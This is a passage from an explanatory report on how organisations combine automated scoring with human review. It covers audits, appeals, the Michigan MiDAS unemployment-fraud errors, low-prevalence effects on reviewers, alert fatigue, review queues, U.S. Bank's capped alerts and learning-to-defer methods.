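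Comparing claims just above and just below the line also shows how much review achieves. A claim scored 1.19% is almost the same as one scored 1.21%, but only the second gets a review. If undetected fraud costs the insurer an average of $24 per claim just below the line and $5 just above it, review prevents about $19 of losses per claim. The insurer can weigh this against the $10 cost of a review and the harm to honest customers whose claims reviewers refuse. This estimate includes only frauds that come to light later, and it is unreliable if fraudsters aim for scores just below the line.

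Below-threshold testing needs fewer checks than a general audit because frauds are more common near the threshold. But it can't detect frauds with very low scores, such as 0.1%, so it works best alongside random checks of the other unreviewed cases.

### Appeals and complaints

Appeals uncover some mistakes without any sampling. But people appeal only if they know about the decision, think they can win and have the time, so the reversal rate (the share of appeals that succeed) is a poor estimate of the share of all decisions that are wrong.

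Suppose two insurers each refuse 1,000 claims. At the first, 50 refusals are wrong, and at the second, 500 are. At each insurer, 40 wrongly refused customers and 10 correctly refused customers appeal, and the appeals staff decide every case correctly. Both insurers have a reversal rate of 80%, although the second makes ten times as many mistakes as the first.

A reversal doesn't always mean the first decision was unreasonable. The State of Michigan (2017) noted in *Michigan's unemployment agency completes review of fraud determination cases* that appeal hearings often bring out facts the agency didn't have before. And if appeals staff apply the same faulty rule as the software, they will reverse few of its decisions.

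Appeals are more useful as a warning, since a sudden rise in successful appeals gives an organisation a reason to investigate. It can then review a random sample of refusals that nobody appealed against. A few dozen cases would be enough to show the difference between the two insurers.

Complaints about wrong approvals depend on a victim noticing the error. A cardholder may report an unfamiliar payment, but an insurer's honest customers never see the false claims that raise their premiums. On a platform, the number of complaints also depends on how many people see a post, so a scam that reaches only a few people may attract none.

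### Michigan's unemployment-fraud system

Michigan had probably missed too much unemployment fraud before it automated its fraud findings. During the recession that began in 2007, state auditors found that the unemployment agency might have overlooked millions of dollars in overpayments and had failed to collect fraud penalties for over three years, according to the University of Michigan's Ford School (2024). The agency hired contractors to build the Michigan Integrated Data Automated System (MiDAS), which opened to claimants in October 2013.

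MiDAS applied fixed rules, called logic trees, instead of using confidence scores. The U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Michigan described these rules in *Cahoo v. Fast Enterprises LLC* (2020). When wage records didn't match a person's benefit claims, MiDAS sent a questionnaire. People who used email had 10 days to answer, and people who used paper had 14. If they missed the deadline, the system found that they had committed intentional fraud. Some multiple-choice answers led to the same finding even if the person said the mistake was unintentional.

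MiDAS then sent demands for the overpaid benefits and a penalty of two to four times that amount. If nobody appealed within 30 days, the state could take the money from tax refunds and wages. Many people learned of the finding only after the deadline because of notification errors. Patti Jo Cahoo received a demand for $34,475, including a $28,380 penalty, after she failed to answer a questionnaire posted to her online account. She said she hadn't seen it, though she admitted deleting some of the agency's emails. An examiner had opened her case, so it wasn't fully automatic.

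Many of the mistakes occurred because the agency took wages that employers reported by the quarter and spread them evenly over the weeks. A person who earned $6,000 in the first month of a quarter and then lost the job would appear to have earned about $460 in every week, including the weeks of unemployment. This practice accounted for 72% of reversals in an interim review of cases with some staff involvement, according to the State of Michigan's *Unemployment Insurance Agency making progress in reviewing insurance fraud determinations* (2017).

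The agency later reviewed its fraud findings in stages.

| Cases reviewed | Number | Share reversed |
|---|---|---|
| First review of automatic findings, 2016 | 22,427 | 93% |
| Final review, decided by computer alone | 40,195 | 85% |
| Final review, started by computer and referred to an investigator | 22,589 | 44% |

The first row comes from Michigan Building Trades' *Enhanced state reviews take second look at 'false' unemployment claims* (2017). People often quote its 93% as the system's error rate, but the final review covered more cases and found a lower rate. The State of Michigan concluded that in most of the reversed cases, people had received benefits they weren't entitled to but hadn't intended fraud.

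Appeals had given an early warning of these errors. FOX 17's *State audit shows unemployment agency's computer failed* (2016) reported state auditors' finding that judges upheld the agency in only 8% of the fraud cases that reached them. The backlog of appeals of all kinds had peaked at more than 26,000 in April 2015. But appeals resolved only 4,955 of the fraud cases from this period, and the final review reversed about 44,000 findings that nobody had appealed. Even if all of those fraud appeals had succeeded, they would have corrected only about a tenth of the mistakes.

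Staff also noticed the problem. The head of the agency's policy group, a lawyer, testified that he had recommended against using the logic trees for fraud and that the agency ignored his advice. The agency's director had the automatic findings turned off around August 2015, after employees told her that the system was finding fraud too often, according to the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Michigan's 2021 ruling in the same case. She still testified that, apart from occasional hiccups, "it did what we thought it was to do." That September, the US Department of Labor told her that an automated system may not make fraud findings, and in November it formally concluded that the practice had broken federal rules. The scale of the errors became public only after US Representative Sander Levin asked for a review (Associated Press, 2017).

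By August 2017 the agency was refunding more than $20.8 million, and Michigan later banned fraud findings based solely on discrepancies found by computer. In 2022 the state agreed to settle a class action for $20 million. In 2023, in a separate case, *Cahoo v. SAS Institute, Inc.*, a federal appeals court ruled that two supervisors were immune from a lawsuit by Cahoo and three others. The court didn't decide whether the questionnaires and notices had violated the plaintiffs' rights, according to the opinion on FindLaw.

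A very small audit could have exposed errors this common. If the agency had checked 20 randomly chosen findings made by the computer alone, it should have expected to reverse about 17. But the auditors would have had to contact claimants and employers, because applying the same logic trees to the same records would have led them to the same conclusions as MiDAS.

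## How the remaining cases affect reviewers' accuracy

Audits, appeals and ordinary reviews all depend on people recognising bad cases. The cost formulas used fixed error rates for reviewers, but those rates may change once software takes over part of the work. Bainbridge (1983), in *Ironies of Automation*, explained why with examples from industrial plants and aircraft. Engineers automate the tasks they understand and leave operators with the ones they couldn't automate. Operators then have less practice than before, but must take over when something unusual happens, which requires more skill than normal running. Bainbridge warned that taking away the easy parts of a job can make the difficult parts harder.

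A claims handler gets more practice than someone watching a control panel, because the handler still decides claims all day. But routing can make fraud rarer or more common in the handler's queue, and it raises the share of claims that are hard to judge.

### How common fraud is in the queue

At the insurer with 100,000 claims a month, the model flags 5,850 claims and handlers review them all. Suppose the insurer adds an upper threshold so that the software automatically refuses the 750 most suspicious claims.

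| Stream | Claims | Fraudulent | Prevalence |
|---|---|---|---|
| All claims | 100,000 | 1,000 | 1% |
| Flagged claims | 5,850 | 900 | 15% |
| Refused automatically | 750 | 700 | 93% |
| Left for handlers | 5,100 | 200 | 4% |

Automatically paying the clearly honest claims raises the share of fraud among the claims left for reviewers, but automatically refusing the clear frauds reverses most of that rise. Reviewers may then miss more of the remaining fraud, because people tend to miss more of what they are searching for when it is rare, which psychologists call the prevalence effect.

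### Why people miss rare targets

Psychologists explain the effect with signal detection theory, a way of analysing yes-or-no judgements. Each claim gives the handler some impression of how suspicious it is. Frauds look more suspicious on average, but some honest claims look worse than some frauds. Sensitivity, written d′, is the distance between the average fraud and the average honest claim, measured in standard deviations. The criterion, k, is how suspicious a claim must look before the handler refuses it. If the impressions follow a bell curve for each group, then

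miss rate = Φ(k − d′)

false-alarm rate = 1 − Φ(k)

where Φ(x) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below x. The handlers in the earlier cost example missed 20% of frauds and refused 5% of honest claims, which corresponds to a d′ of about 2.5 and a k of about 1.6. If they raise k to about 2.2, they miss 40% of frauds and refuse only 1.3% of honest claims. They can still tell the two apart as well as before, but they have become readier to answer "honest".

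This shift can be sensible. If a handler considers a missed fraud twice as bad as a wrong refusal, the lower criterion is best when 15% of claims are fraudulent, and the higher one is almost exactly the best when 4% are. Across the 5,100 claims in the queue, raising the criterion cuts total mistakes from 285 to about 143.

But the number of fraudulent claims that handlers pay doubles, from 40 to 80. A missed fraud costs the insurer $2,000 and a wrong refusal costs $200, so the monthly cost of mistakes rises from $129,000 to about $173,000. At those costs, the handlers should have stayed close to their original criterion, though an insurer that judged them by their percentage of correct decisions would see an improvement.

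### Misses in laboratories, airports and clinics

Much of the research follows an experiment by Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner (2005), in which people looked for tools in cluttered pictures. According to *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect*, participants missed 7% of the tools when half the pictures contained one and 30% when one picture in a hundred did. *Prevalence effects in newly trained airport checkpoint screeners* (Wolfe, Brunelli and colleagues, 2013) found that screeners who had just finished their training also detected fewer targets when targets were rare.

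The strongest evidence from a real workplace comes from breast screening. In *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It*, Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013) added 100 old mammograms, 50 of them with cancer, to the normal work of 14 radiologists at an American hospital. They spread the cases over nine months, so only about 1% of the mammograms the radiologists read showed cancer. Nine months after that phase ended, six of the radiologists read all 100 in a laboratory, where half had cancer. The radiologists missed 30% of the cancers in the clinic and 12% in the laboratory. They wrongly flagged 20% of the healthy women in the clinic and 27% in the laboratory, although chance could explain that difference. All six laboratory readers found seven of the 15 cancers missed in the clinic.

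The two settings differed in more than prevalence. In the laboratory, the radiologists knew they were in a study and no patient was waiting for the result. Evans and colleagues argue that this should have made them less careful, but the design can't rule out other explanations.

Caruso, Fox and colleagues (2026), in *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect*, combined 62 comparisons from 29 publications. Each compared searches with a target in 40% to 60% of trials to searches with a target in 1% to 30%. The criterion shifted by 1.80 on the Hedges' g scale, a very large effect, while sensitivity showed no reliable change. The analysis found no reliable difference between professionals and novices. Shifts tended to be larger in small studies, which suggests that some small studies with weak results went unpublished, so the true average may be lower.

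The shift was also about 0.05 larger for each extra percentage point of difference in prevalence. At that rate, a fall from 15% to 4% would add roughly 0.6. This is only a rough guide for an insurer, because most of the experiments tested prevalence between 2% and 5% and few tested between 10% and 30%. The effect also doesn't always appear. Caruso and colleagues describe a test on spotting road hazards in which it appeared only when people received feedback on their answers.

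A queue with plenty of fraud can still contain very rare types of fraud. Mitroff and Biggs, in *The ultra-rare-item effect*, analysed millions of trials from a game where players looked for illegal items. According to the Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed*, players found 92% of the items that appeared more than 1% of the time but only 27% of those that appeared less than 0.15% of the time. So a handler who refuses forged receipts every day could still overlook a claim in a dead customer's name.

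### Labelling rare cases

In *Managing Cognitive Bias in Human Labeling Operations for Rare-Event AI*, Epping, Caplin and colleagues (2026) studied how organisations can correct this bias when people label data. In all their experiments, people judged whether white blood cells in pictures were cancerous. They first reanalysed laboratory data from 96 students. In one experiment, 39 students judged blocks of pictures in which 25%, 50% or 75% of the cells were cancerous. In the other, 57 students started with two blocks at 50% and then did 12 blocks at either 10% or 90%. The experimenters told the students the percentage before each block and gave no feedback after the practice rounds.

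Misses rose and false alarms fell as cancerous cells became rarer. When 10% of the cells were cancerous, the students missed 51.1% of them on average. When 90% were cancerous, they called more than half of the normal cells cancerous. The second kind of error is a risk for organisations that have people confirm proposed refusals. Of the 750 claims that the insurer's software would refuse, 93% are fraudulent. A handler who checks these claims may come to expect fraud and refuse many of the 50 honest ones too.

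Many organisations try to reduce human error by asking several people about each case and taking the majority answer. If three people independently recognise a bad case with probability p, the majority recognises it with probability

p³ + 3p²(1 − p)

A majority vote among three people who each catch 80% of bad cases will catch about 90% of them. If each person catches only 40%, the vote will catch about 35%, because voting strengthens whichever answer is already more common. These figures assume that people make mistakes independently, which is optimistic when they share the same bias. When Epping and colleagues took the majority of seven students' answers, the groups missed even more cancerous cells at 10% prevalence than individuals did. At 25% prevalence, where individuals were right more often than wrong, voting helped.

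The second part was a field experiment on DiagnosUs, an app where people label medical images in contests for small prizes. Two of the researchers have ties to Centaur Labs, the company behind it. The 290 participants judged pictures of cells and received feedback on a third of them. Of the remaining pictures, 20% showed cancerous cells. The researchers varied whether cancerous cells made up 20% or 50% of the pictures with feedback, and whether participants gave a yes-or-no answer or a probability.

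When 50% of the feedback pictures showed cancerous cells, participants missed fewer cancerous cells and raised more false alarms, so the two kinds of error became much more even, although the prevalence among the other pictures hadn't changed. At 20% prevalence, asking participants for probabilities made little difference to how many cancerous cells each person missed, but it gave better results when the researchers averaged nine people's answers, because a hesitant "no" then counted for less than a firm one.

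The researchers also recalibrated the probabilities with this formula, where p is the original answer and f the corrected one:

ln(f ÷ (1 − f)) = α × ln(p ÷ (1 − p)) + β

The researchers estimated α and β from the pictures with known answers. A positive β moves answers towards "cancerous". For example, when α and β are both 1, an answer of 35% becomes 59%. The results differed greatly depending on whether they corrected only each person's answers or also the group's average.

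| Method, with 20% cancerous cells in the feedback | Cancerous cells missed |
|---|---|
| One person, without correction | 35–40% |
| Nine people, yes or no | 28% |
| Nine people, each person corrected separately | About 55% |
| Nine people, each person and then the group corrected | About 9% |

Correcting each person separately made the misses worse, perhaps because each participant had judged too few pictures with known answers to give stable estimates. The group averages were then far too low. About three-quarters of the cells that a group rated between 29% and 43% likely to be cancerous were in fact cancerous. The second correction moved many of these ratings above 50%, and false alarms stayed at about 3%.

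Image-recognition models trained on the labels reproduced most of the pattern. Those trained on the yes-or-no answers missed 24% of cancerous cells, compared with 28% in the labels. An insurer that retrains its model on its handlers' decisions could therefore pass their bias on to the model.

The best method may be too expensive for claims, since nine reviews at $10 each would cost $90 a claim. Epping and colleagues caution that the bias may differ in other fields, including content moderation.

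### When a category widens

Rarity can have the opposite effect. In *Prevalence-induced concept change in human judgment*, Levari, Gilbert and colleagues (2018) showed people 1,000 dots that ranged from very purple to very blue and asked whether each was blue. After 200 dots, the researchers made blue ones rarer for some participants, who then started to call purple dots blue. This happened even when the researchers warned people about the change, told them to be consistent or paid them for being consistent.

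The same thing happened with more complex judgements. As threatening faces became rarer, participants judged more of the neutral faces to be threatening. In another study, participants acted as members of an ethics board and read 240 research proposals. Those who saw fewer unethical proposals as the study went on began to reject ambiguous ones that they would have accepted earlier. Levari and colleagues attribute this to people's tendency to compare each thing with others they saw recently. If software removes all the obvious hate speech, a moderator might similarly start to treat rude posts as hateful.

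Feedback seems to determine which effect appears. People who learn the right answer after every case keep hearing "no target" and come to expect it. People who get no feedback may doubt that so many "no" answers can be right, and lower their criterion for saying "yes". Caruso and colleagues found that feedback after every trial made the shift towards "no" larger by about 0.97. Withholding feedback usually only weakens this shift in searches for hidden objects, but can reverse it when people classify one thing at a time.

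Claims handlers and moderators classify cases one at a time and often don't learn whether they were right, so their category might widen. But the students who judged blood cells also had no feedback, and they missed more cancerous cells when these were rare, probably because the experimenters had told them how rare the cells were. Handlers who know that most claims in their queue turn out to be honest may also miss more of the dishonest ones.

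### A queue of hard cases

Hard cases would cause errors even if fraud stayed at 15% of the queue. Once software has removed the clear cases, the remaining frauds look more like the honest claims, so sensitivity falls. If d′ drops from 2.5 to 1.5, handlers who still refuse 5% of honest claims will miss about 56% of frauds. To bring misses back to 20%, they would have to refuse about a quarter of honest claims. A manager can correct a shifted criterion by persuading handlers to be more suspicious, but to regain sensitivity, handlers need more information about the claim or more skill.

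Handlers will also agree with each other less often. If two handlers each judge 95% of ordinary claims correctly and make their mistakes independently, they agree on about 90% of those claims. If each judges only 70% of harder claims correctly, they agree on 58%. The right answer is also harder to establish for these claims, because an expert's second opinion is less reliable.

Handlers' overall accuracy can fall after routing even if they are as good as before at each kind of claim. Suppose a handler is right on 98% of easy claims and 75% of hard ones. If 80 of every 100 claims are easy, the handler's overall accuracy is about 93%. If only the hard claims remain after routing, it falls to 75%. An insurer has to compare decisions on the same kind of claim before and after routing to know whether the handler's performance has changed.

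Reviewers' accuracy may well change over time. Handlers learn from easy cases what an ordinary claim looks like, and a new employee who sees only doubtful ones may never learn this. Bainbridge pointed out that people recall knowledge more readily if they use it often, and that they develop it only by using it and finding out whether it worked. She reported a concern that automated plants were relying on operators who had learned the job by hand, and that later generations would not have those skills. An insurer could be in the same position if its best handlers joined before it introduced the software.

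There is little evidence for this in review queues. Bainbridge wrote about machinery, and the radiologists in the clinic read every mammogram, including the easy ones. None of these experiments followed handlers or moderators before and after software took over their easy cases. An insurer could test this by randomly assigning some handlers to a queue of hard claims and others to a mixed queue, and giving both groups the same set of claims with known answers at the start and again after six months. Without such results, nobody can say how large the loss of skill is, or whether people who specialise in hard claims become better at them.

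### What more misses do to the thresholds

In the earlier cost example, handlers who missed 20% of frauds and refused 5% of honest claims should have reviewed claims scored between about 1.2% and 30.5%. If their miss rate rises to 40%, the upper threshold falls to 180/990, or about 18%. If their false alarm rate also falls to 1.3%, as signal detection theory predicts, the upper threshold barely changes further, but the lower one drops to about 1.0%. If the handlers' idea of fraud widens instead and their false alarm rate doubles to 10%, the main effect is to raise the lower threshold to about 1.9%.

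With the threshold at 18%, the insurer would automatically refuse even more honest customers, and the threshold could then fall further. When the insurer refuses more claims automatically, fewer frauds reach the handlers, who may miss a larger share of them because they are rarer. At a 60% miss rate, the upper threshold would be about 13%. The formula uses a miss rate measured once, but that rate depends partly on where the insurer sets the threshold.

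Approve-only automation avoids this spiral because the clear frauds stay in the queue, which keeps prevalence at 15%. The insurer pays an extra $7,500 a month for 750 more reviews, and it also loses money on any clear frauds that handlers wrongly pay.

### Known cases, feedback and ordinary cases

An insurer can also make fraud more common in the queue by adding known cases, such as old frauds under invented names. Raising prevalence from 4% to 15% would take about 665 of these seeded cases a month and add 13% to the number of reviews. Evans and colleagues suggest using seeded cases for routine quality checks, and none of their radiologists reported recognising one in the clinic. Seeding 100 frauds is enough to estimate roughly how often handlers miss them. If handlers miss 40, the true miss rate for such frauds is probably between 30% and 50%. However, somebody caught the old frauds, so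 they may be easier to detect than those that everyone misses.

Seeding the queue with known cases works less well as a way to stop reviewers missing rare ones. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* (2016) tested inserted cases in two laboratory experiments against the usual Australian practice of having two people read each mammogram. The inserted cases shifted the criterion (how much evidence people needed before reporting cancer) in the first experiment, but they didn't improve sensitivity. Signal detection theory would suggest this result, because seeded cases change what people expect without making fraud easier to recognise. *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*, which studies a similar remedy, describes the effect as particularly stubborn.

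Other remedies have a mixed record. An earlier study by Wolfe's group tried seven, including working in pairs and forcing people to answer more slowly. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* explains that only one increased detection. It added short bursts of frequent targets with feedback between longer periods of rare targets without feedback, and it also increased false alarms. A burst of this kind later helped the newly trained airport screeners. Larger rewards for rare targets help people find them, but *Graded prioritisation of targets in search* found that prevalence had a stronger effect than reward.

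Some experimenters reduced misses by telling people they had overlooked targets when they hadn't. An employer that did this would be deceiving its staff, and similarly exaggerated feedback in one mammogram study made people far too ready to see cancer. Honest feedback on a balanced set of known cases, as in the DiagnosUs contests, is easier to defend. Feedback on every ordinary claim could backfire, because nearly all of it would confirm that the claim was honest.

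Bainbridge suggested letting operators control the plant by hand for a short time each shift. The equivalent for claims handlers is to mix ordinary claims into the queue, which gives them practice and something to compare the hard ones with. But ordinary claims are nearly all honest, so adding them makes fraud rarer in the queue. If handlers also check 3,000 random claims a month as an audit sample, only about 2.5% of the claims they see will be fraudulent, and about 0.1% of those in the audit. With fraud this rare, handlers may miss some of the cases the audit is meant to find.

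The insurer can correct for frauds its handlers miss by adding known frauds to the audit. If handlers find three frauds in the random sample but catch only 60 of 100 known ones, the sample probably contained about five. The insurer should then raise its estimate of the frauds it paid without human review from 94 to about 157.

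## Whether reviewers can keep up with the queue

Audits and seeded frauds take up reviewers' time, and the insurer with 100,000 claims a month has little to spare. Its model flags 5,850 claims a month. At 12 minutes each, they take 1,170 hours, which is the full capacity of nine handlers who each spend 130 hours a month on reviews. Since 85% of the flagged claims are honest, 990 of those hours go on false alerts. Reviewers spend 78 minutes for every fraud in the queue. An audit sample of 3,000 claims would add another 600 hours.

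### Why most alerts are false

When fraud is rare, even a small error rate on honest claims produces more alerts than the frauds do. The share of alerts that are fraudulent is

(prevalence × share of frauds flagged) ÷ (share of all claims flagged)

About 15% of the claims the insurer's model flags are fraudulent ((1% × 90%) ÷ 5.85%). If only one claim in a thousand were fraudulent, that share would fall below 2%. For half the flagged claims to be fraudulent at the present prevalence of 1%, the model would have to flag about 0.9% of honest claims instead of 5%, and still catch 90% of frauds.

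The same thing happens with more realistic data. In *Cost-Sensitive Learning to Defer to Multiple Experts with Workload Constraints*, Alves, Leitão and colleagues (2024) used a million artificial bank-account applications, 1.1% of them fraudulent, modelled on real ones. When they set their model to flag 5% of honest applications, about 11% of its alerts were frauds, and that share fell below 6% when they set it to flag 15%.

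Automating half of an insurer's flagged claims usually removes less than half of the work, because the claims that software can settle are usually the quick ones. If half of the 5,850 claims take four minutes each and the other half take 20, the average is 12 minutes. Automating the quick half would then save 195 of the 1,170 hours, leaving the handlers with five-sixths of the work.

### How waiting times grow

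Nine handlers with exactly 1,170 hours of work would never keep up. Claims arrive unevenly, so handlers are sometimes idle, and they can't recover that time when several claims arrive at once. The table shows what happens to one handler who takes 12 minutes per claim on average, if claims arrive at random and review times vary widely (following an exponential distribution).

| Share of time busy | Average claims waiting or under review | Average wait before review |
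|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1 | 12 minutes |
| 80% | 4 | 48 minutes |
| 90% | 9 | 1 hour 48 minutes |
| 95% | 19 | 3 hours 48 minutes |
| 99% | 99 | 19 hours 48 minutes |

Going from 90% to 99% adds a tenth to the handler's work and makes the queue 11 times as long. The waits come from a standard formula, which Bartolucci and Vivo (2026), in *Queue & AI*, use to study work that people share with AI:

average wait = load ÷ (1 − load) × (1 + c²) ÷ 2 × average review time

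Load is the share of time the handler is busy, and c is the standard deviation of review times divided by their average. In the table, c is 1. If every review took exactly 12 minutes, c would be zero and the waits would halve.

Sharing a queue helps much more. With ten handlers, the insurer would have 1,300 hours for 1,170 hours of work, a load of 90%. If each handler had a separate queue, a claim would wait 1 hour 48 minutes on average. If all ten took claims from one queue, the wait would be about eight minutes, because a claim waits only when everyone is busy. The insurer loses some of this benefit if certain claims need a specialist.

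The wait depends on how much task times vary as well as on their average, so a tool that saves time on average can still lengthen the queue. In an example from Bartolucci and Vivo, a person takes an hour to do a task alone, with little variation. With AI, the person spends half an hour checking a draft, but 15% of drafts contain an error that the check misses, and each of these later takes more than two hours to fix. The average time falls to 51 minutes, but the times vary far more. If one task arrives every two hours, the average wait rises from 33 minutes to 42. The AI shortens the wait only when people working alone would be busy more than about 76% of the time.

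Bartolucci and Vivo also calculate how many tasks an overloaded team must use the AI for before its queue stops growing. With eight handlers, the insurer would be 130 hours short each month. A tool that cut the average claim from 12 minutes to 10, including later corrections, would save 195 hours a month if handlers used it on every claim. They would have to use it on more than two-thirds of claims to keep up.

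Hiring more reviewers helps for a limited time if the work keeps growing. In *Flow-by-Flow*, Naito (2026) treats reviewers' workload as the number of cases multiplied by the time each one takes. If the workload grows by 30% a year, doubling the staff lets them keep up for only 2.6 years longer. Naito's calculation suits work such as patent applications, where anyone can submit more using AI. An insurer's claims are limited by the number of its customers, though fraudsters can also use AI to write more claims.

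### Alert fatigue

Reviewers who keep up may still check each alert less carefully. Most of the evidence on alert fatigue comes from medicine, because hospital software records both the warning and what the doctor did next. A 2006 review by van der Sijs and colleagues found that doctors overrode between 49% and 96% of drug-safety warnings. Many of those overrides were probably right. Nanji and colleagues (2014) found that doctors treating outpatients overrode 53% of about 157,000 warnings. The researchers reviewed a sample of these overrides and judged about half to be appropriate.

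Ancker and colleagues (2017) used three and a half years of records from 112 primary-care clinicians to examine whether clinicians dismissed alerts because of their workload or because of the quality of the alerts. Clinicians who saw more patients were no more likely to dismiss alerts. But the likelihood of accepting a reminder fell by 30% for each additional reminder in the same visit, and by 10% for each rise of five percentage points in the share of reminders that repeated an earlier one for the same patient. Acceptance of newly introduced reminders didn't decline over time, as it would if clinicians simply got used to them. The study was observational, and patients who trigger many reminders may differ in other ways, but it suggests that uninformative alerts reduce acceptance more than a heavy workload does.

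Laboratory work also suggests that the accuracy of alarms affects how people respond to them. Bliss and colleagues (1995) gave people a task to do while alarms went off, 25%, 50% or 75% of which were genuine. Most people responded to a share of alarms that roughly matched the share that were genuine. If claims handlers did this, they would look properly at about 15% of the claims in the queue. But handlers are less free to ignore alerts, because deciding the claims is their job, so fatigue is more likely to lead to hasty approvals.

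The evidence from banks and security teams is less direct. The Bank Policy Institute, an American trade group, reported in 2018 that 19 banks had reviewed about 16 million money-laundering alerts in the previous year and filed about 640,000 suspicious-activity reports, or one for every 25 alerts, although one report can cover several alerts. Alahmadi, Axon and Martinovic (2022) surveyed 20 people and interviewed 21 who work in security operations centres, where analysts watch for attacks on computer networks. The study didn't measure a false-positive rate, although its title includes "99% False Positives". The analysts said that many false alarms were accurate detections of something harmless, such as unusual but authorised activity by a colleague. A better model may not remove these alarms unless it also has information about what the organisation permits. Neither study measured whether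 analysts became less attentive.

### Moderators and distressing material

For content moderators, the cases left for human review can be more distressing as well as harder to judge. Suppose 25 moderators share 10,000 posts a day, of which 200 are distressing. Each moderator sees 400 posts, including eight distressing ones. If software then handles 8,000 of the harmless posts and the company keeps only five moderators, each still sees 400 posts, but 40 are distressing because fewer people share the same 200 distressing posts.

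Software can also reduce exposure by removing the worst posts without human review. In this example, it would have to handle 160 of the 200 distressing posts to bring each moderator back to eight. Platforms therefore have a reason to automate the removal of clear cases of violence or abuse even when they can afford to have people review them. Automated removal, however, conflicts with the view that a person should approve every removal.

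In a survey of moderators by Spence and colleagues (2024), those who more often saw distressing content reported more psychological distress and secondary trauma (symptoms that come from witnessing other people's suffering). The survey was taken at one point in time, so it can't establish that the content caused the symptoms, and it didn't compare moderators before and after automation. In 2020 Facebook agreed, without admitting wrongdoing, to pay $52 million to settle a lawsuit by American moderators who said the work had harmed their mental health. Employers can reduce exposure by rotating people between queues, limiting their hours on the worst material or blurring images until the moderator needs to see them. The first two measures take more staff time, so they lengthen the queue unless the employer hires more people.

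### U.S. Bank's limit on alerts

According to the Justice Department, U.S. Bank kept its queue manageable between 2009 and 2014 by capping the number of alerts from its monitoring software, and based the caps on how many staff it had to investigate them. In February 2018 the department charged the bank's parent company, U.S. Bancorp, with failing to maintain an adequate programme against money laundering and failing to report suspicious activity.

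The bank had evidence that it was missing suspicious transactions. Its staff tested samples of transactions that fell just below the alert thresholds, and in November 2011 they found that between 30% and 80% of those tested over the previous year had led to a suspicious-activity report. The bank should have lowered its thresholds in response, but it stopped the tests in 2012. FinCEN, the US Treasury's financial-crime agency, concluded that the caps had caused the bank to miss thousands of suspicious transactions.

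A later review of six months of transactions produced 24,179 additional alerts and 2,121 reports. About 91% of those alerts led to no report, so the bank would have needed many more investigators to find the alerts that did. U.S. Bancorp agreed to pay $613 million in penalties to four agencies, and the Justice Department deferred prosecution. In 2020 FinCEN also fined the bank's former chief operational risk officer $450,000.

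Every organisation has to consider its staff numbers when it sets a threshold. U.S. Bank set its thresholds without considering the harm that unreviewed transactions might cause, and it stopped its tests when they began to show this. Researchers have developed several methods that weigh the harm of leaving a case unreviewed against the harm of a longer queue.

### Sending fewer cases when the queue is long

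In Wang and Rachev's model of an unreliable classifier, described earlier, the best threshold rises as the queue grows. Lykouris and Weng (2024), in *Learning to Defer in Content Moderation*, apply a similar idea to different kinds of post. Their software decides whether to keep or remove a post, then estimates how much harm that decision, if wrong, could do over the whole time people will view the post. It multiplies this estimate by a fixed weight and sends the post to a reviewer if the result is at least the number of similar posts already waiting. A post with a weighted harm of 6 would join a queue of five similar posts but not a queue of eight.

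The rule can choose posts that aren't near the borderline if posts of their kind vary widely in harm. Posts of one kind may be slightly harmful on average and vary little, so a reviewer would rarely change the decision. Another kind may be harmless on average but include a few very harmful posts. Review is worth more for the second kind, even though a threshold based on average harm would favour the first.

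Lykouris and Weng measure each rule's extra loss relative to an ideal rule that gets reviews without delay. If posts stay in view 100 times as long, the extra loss from automating everything, or from sending everything to people, can grow 100-fold. The upper limit they prove on their own rule's extra loss grows only tenfold. In a simulation where staffing repeatedly fell from nine reviewers to two, their rule's extra loss stayed close to zero, much lower than that of five rules that ignored the queue.

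Lykouris and Weng's second simulation shows how a busy queue can make the problem of selective labels worse. The software had to learn which posts were harmful from reviews alone. One kind of post was harmful 95% of the time, but a version of the rule that considered only the immediate benefit of each review never sent these posts to a person, so the software never learned that they were usually harmful. They solved this by giving priority to one post at a time from a kind whose harmfulness is still uncertain. They assume that reviewers are always right and tested the method only in simulation.

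*To Defer or Not to Defer?* (Saketos, Réveillard and colleagues, October 2026) studies the same problem for language models. Its algorithm, KL-PBD, starts with no information about how reliable the model's confidence is. It receives the right answer to a question only if it sends the question to an expert, and only after the expert has dealt with it. Like Wang and Rachev's rule, it weighs the expected cost of an error against the cost of a review and a longer queue.

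For each level of confidence, KL-PBD uses the lowest accuracy that is reasonably consistent with the expert answers so far. It therefore sends many questions to the expert at first and learns from the answers. A version that used the average accuracy instead could overestimate the model's accuracy after a few chance successes, then stop collecting the expert answers that would have corrected the estimate.

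The researchers tested KL-PBD on mathematics and medical exam questions, using small Qwen models and a simulated queue. They measured a model's confidence by how many of its 20 answers to a question agreed. At the costs they chose, the best rule never sends a question to the expert if the model is right more than about 69% of the time on similar questions, and this limit falls as the queue grows. On the medical questions, agreement was a poor guide to accuracy. Even when all 20 answers agreed, the two models were right only 79% and 68% of the time. A rule that took agreement at face value had 20 to 65 times as much avoidable cost as the best version of KL-PBD. On the mathematics questions, where agreement was a better guide, that rule did about as well as the standard version of KL-PBD. The simulated experts were never wrong and took no longer over hard questions than easy ones.

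### Dividing cases among reviewers with limited time

Methods that send each case to whoever judges it best can overload the best reviewer. Alves and colleagues, most of whom work for the fraud-detection company Feedzai, developed a method called DeCCaF that limits how many cases each analyst receives. One model estimates the chance of fraud, and another estimates how likely each analyst is to judge a case correctly. A solver then divides a whole batch of cases as well as it can within the limits.

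Considering the batch as a whole can change who gets a case. Suppose two analysts have time for one case each.

| | First case | Second case |
|---|---|---|
| Analyst A's chance of being right | 95% | 90% |
| Analyst B's chance of being right | 90% | 60% |

If the system assigns the first case without considering the second, it gives the first to A and leaves the second for B. Together, they should make an average of 0.45 mistakes on the two cases. If A takes the second case and B takes the first, that average should fall to 0.20.

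DeCCaF needs only one analyst's decision on each past case, which is what most companies have. Across a range of fraud-review scenarios, it reduced the cost of wrong decisions by an average of 8.4%. The nine analysts were synthetic, and the researchers programmed their mistakes to depend on the details of each case. The model had to decide about a tenth of the cases, the same share as each analyst, although a real company could let it decide far more. The test therefore shows that DeCCaF can divide work among people with different strengths, if those strengths are as predictable as the synthetic analysts' were.

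### A simulated shortage of analysts

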